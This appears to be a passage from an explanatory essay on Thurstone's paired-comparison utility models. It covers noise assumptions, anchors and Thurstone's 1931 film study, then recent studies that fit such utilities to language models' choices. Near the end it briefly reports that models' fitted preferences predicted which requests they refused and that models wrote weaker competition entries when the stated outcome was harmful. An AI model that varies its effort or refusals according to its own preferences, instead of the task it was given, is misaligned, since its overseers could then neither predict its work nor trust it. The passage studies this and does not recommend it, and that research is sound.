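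He and Natenzon also show how much the utilities depend on assumptions about the noise. If the noise can differ freely from pair to pair, pairwise choices reveal the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. To conclude that A's utility exceeds C's by twice as much as B's does, we have to assume that the noise is equal across pairs or make some other assumption about its size.

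### What the fitted numbers mean

If a model passes these checks, its utilities predict choices among the same options by similar people answering the same question. Under Case V, the ratios between gaps are also meaningful. For example, if the gap from A to C is twice the gap from B to C, it remains twice as large whatever the unit.

The absolute size of a gap between two utilities is harder to interpret, because it is measured relative to the noise in the judgements. A clearer question, a more consistent group of judges, or practice reduces that noise and makes the estimated gaps larger, even though nobody's values have changed.

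Thurstone faced this problem in a study, published in 1931, of whether films change children's attitudes. In May 1929, 240 pupils in Mendota, Illinois, compared thirteen kinds of offender, such as gangsters, drunkards and gamblers, and underlined the one in each pair who they thought deserved the more severe punishment. A week later they saw *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and the next morning they filled in the same form.

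Twelve of the thirteen kept nearly the same relative positions. The exception was the gambler, whom the pupils judged much more severely after the film. Thurstone had thought an interesting gambler in the leading role might make them more lenient.

The spread of the second set of utilities was also slightly smaller, at 0.95 times that of the first. In *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes*, Thurstone attributed this to boredom. He argued that if the pupils filled in the form a hundred times, they would eventually underline almost at random, although they would still think some offences worse than others. He therefore stretched the second scale to match the first before comparing them.

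The stretching relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with these data. If the film had made all the offences seem a little closer together in seriousness, the scale would have narrowed in the same way. The gambler's shift was too large for this to matter. Linacre (2002), in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, refitted the data with a Bradley-Terry model, found standard errors of about 0.05, and confirmed that the shift was highly significant.

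The study had no control group that filled in the form twice without seeing the film. A second experiment partly makes up for this, because 254 pupils in another Illinois town did not change their judgement of bootleggers after Thurstone showed them a film about bootlegging. Repeating the form is therefore not enough to change how pupils rate the offence a film is about. Thurstone also suspected that many of the Mendota pupils had known little about high-stakes gambling, so the film may have changed what they understood by "gambler", and not only how harshly they judged one.

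### Comparing groups

Even when two groups answer the same question, comparing their utilities requires *anchors*, which are options that can be assumed to have the same utilities in both groups. Two anchors fix the zero point and the unit, and the researcher can use further anchors to test whether the assumption is reasonable.

Suppose one group gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a second group gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0. With A and C as anchors, we double the second group's utilities, which puts B at 0.8, so the second group seems to value B more than the first does. With A and B as anchors, we multiply by five and subtract 1.5, which puts C at −1.5, so the second group seems to dislike C. The same answers lead to different interpretations depending on the choice of anchors.

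Thurstone's comparison was safer because twelve offences lay close to one straight line. If there are only a few options, or if many of them moved, the researcher needs outside evidence about which ones are stable.

Repeating questions to each person does not separate the size of a utility gap from the amount of noise, because either a large gap or little noise can make a person's answers consistent. An external unit such as money can help. If the options are holidays with prices, the researcher can express each gap as the price difference that would offset it. This removes the effect of the noise level, but comparing two groups this way still assumes that money matters equally to both.

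### Utilities fitted to AI systems' choices

Researchers have recently fitted Thurstone's model to choices made by language models. The utilities describe the models' answers, not what people value. They are still a demanding test of these checks, because a language model will answer thousands of questions and answer each one more than once.

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. Most questions were asked ten times, with the outcomes presented in both orders. The Case III fit predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer with scale and fell below 1% for the largest models. The paper concludes that large models have coherent value systems.

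The low rate of cycles shows that the answers are not arbitrary. A model that picked a random answer to each pair and stuck to it would produce cycles 25% of the time. But noise alone also produces cycles, about a fifth of the time in the running example. Part of the trend with scale could therefore come from larger models answering more consistently when the same question is repeated.

The models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers interpret this as the models expressing indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, which improved the predictions. An ordinary bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close choices but not those with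 a large gap in utility. Averaging is the right correction in either case, but the improvement doesn't show which explanation is true.

Later studies have replicated the basic result. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 teaching scenarios, collecting ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs. The choices were transitive in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the preferences. For each teaching principle, the scenarios included one that followed it and one that contradicted it, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge.

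### Harder tests of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A consistent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

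| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped more than size did, and the largest model was not the most consistent.

This test is strict because one small dip makes a whole curve fail. Suppose a model's true chances of choosing the seven versions were 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90%. If the 20 answers behind each point were independent draws, the observed curve would still dip at least once about 60% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes repeated answers vary much less, so chance probably explains fewer of the failures than this example suggests. The test's percentages are still better for comparing models than for judging how consistent any one model is.

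Other evidence favours the original claim. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, found fewer cycles in more capable models. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 for choices involving Quora questions, and −0.60 after excluding models with a strong position bias. With the same exclusion, the correlation for a set of work tasks was only −0.25 and not significant. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes the link between consistency and capability as disputed. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, since a model can rank a fixed list without cycles and still respond erratically when an outcome on the list improves.

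Strong stochastic transitivity gives another test of fit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They measured how far the choices violated strong transitivity and compared the result with data simulated from a single ordering. The violations were too large to be due to chance, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

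This result counts against Case V and Bradley-Terry, but not against the Case III model in *Utility Engineering*, which can violate the strong version. However, one of their examples violates the weak version too. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Unless this is a chance result picked from many sets of three, no Thurstone model with a single normal distribution per option can explain it.

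Chawla and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which often predicted held-out pairs better, especially for half-lives and moral dilemmas. They suggest that a language model contains several sets of values. But the mixture also found several orderings for questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. They call this structured confusion. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce some of the same patterns, so better predictions from a mixture don't prove that a model has several sets of values.

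The same fit can also be used to measure damage to a model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* scores how far the predicted preferences are from 50–50, on a scale from 0 to 100. The running example would score 36. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after further training on invented documents, and the paper interprets this drop as a loss of coherence. As with Thurstone's narrowing scale, the drop could come from noisier answers or from outcomes moving closer together in utility, and the score alone can't show which.

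### Do the utilities predict behaviour?

A utility fitted to answers to comparison questions may not predict what the system does elsewhere. *Utility Engineering* tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest language models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions still ask for a stated preference, so they are close to the original task.

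Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a test further removed from the fitted choices. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of AI judges picked the better entry without knowing which outcome each was written for.

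| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The models had room to improve, since a direct appeal for effort worked well. They also wrote worse entries when the stated consequence was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that the outcomes motivate a model.

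The missing zero point allows a narrower reading, because the utilities show which outcome ranks higher but not whether the lower one is bad. Three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved, among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. Even an outcome in the bottom third was therefore usually good, and a model might work as hard for it as for a higher-ranked one.

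Evidence from other settings is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. Every model's answers seemed to put much more weight on the environment than its choices did. The answers also put more weight on the partner's payoff.

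A fitted utility therefore predicts advice and refusals better than it predicts effort or strategy, at least in these experiments. The next test would be more informative if the list of outcomes included "nothing changes", because this would give each model's scale a meaningful zero and researchers could then offer outcomes that the model ranks below zero.
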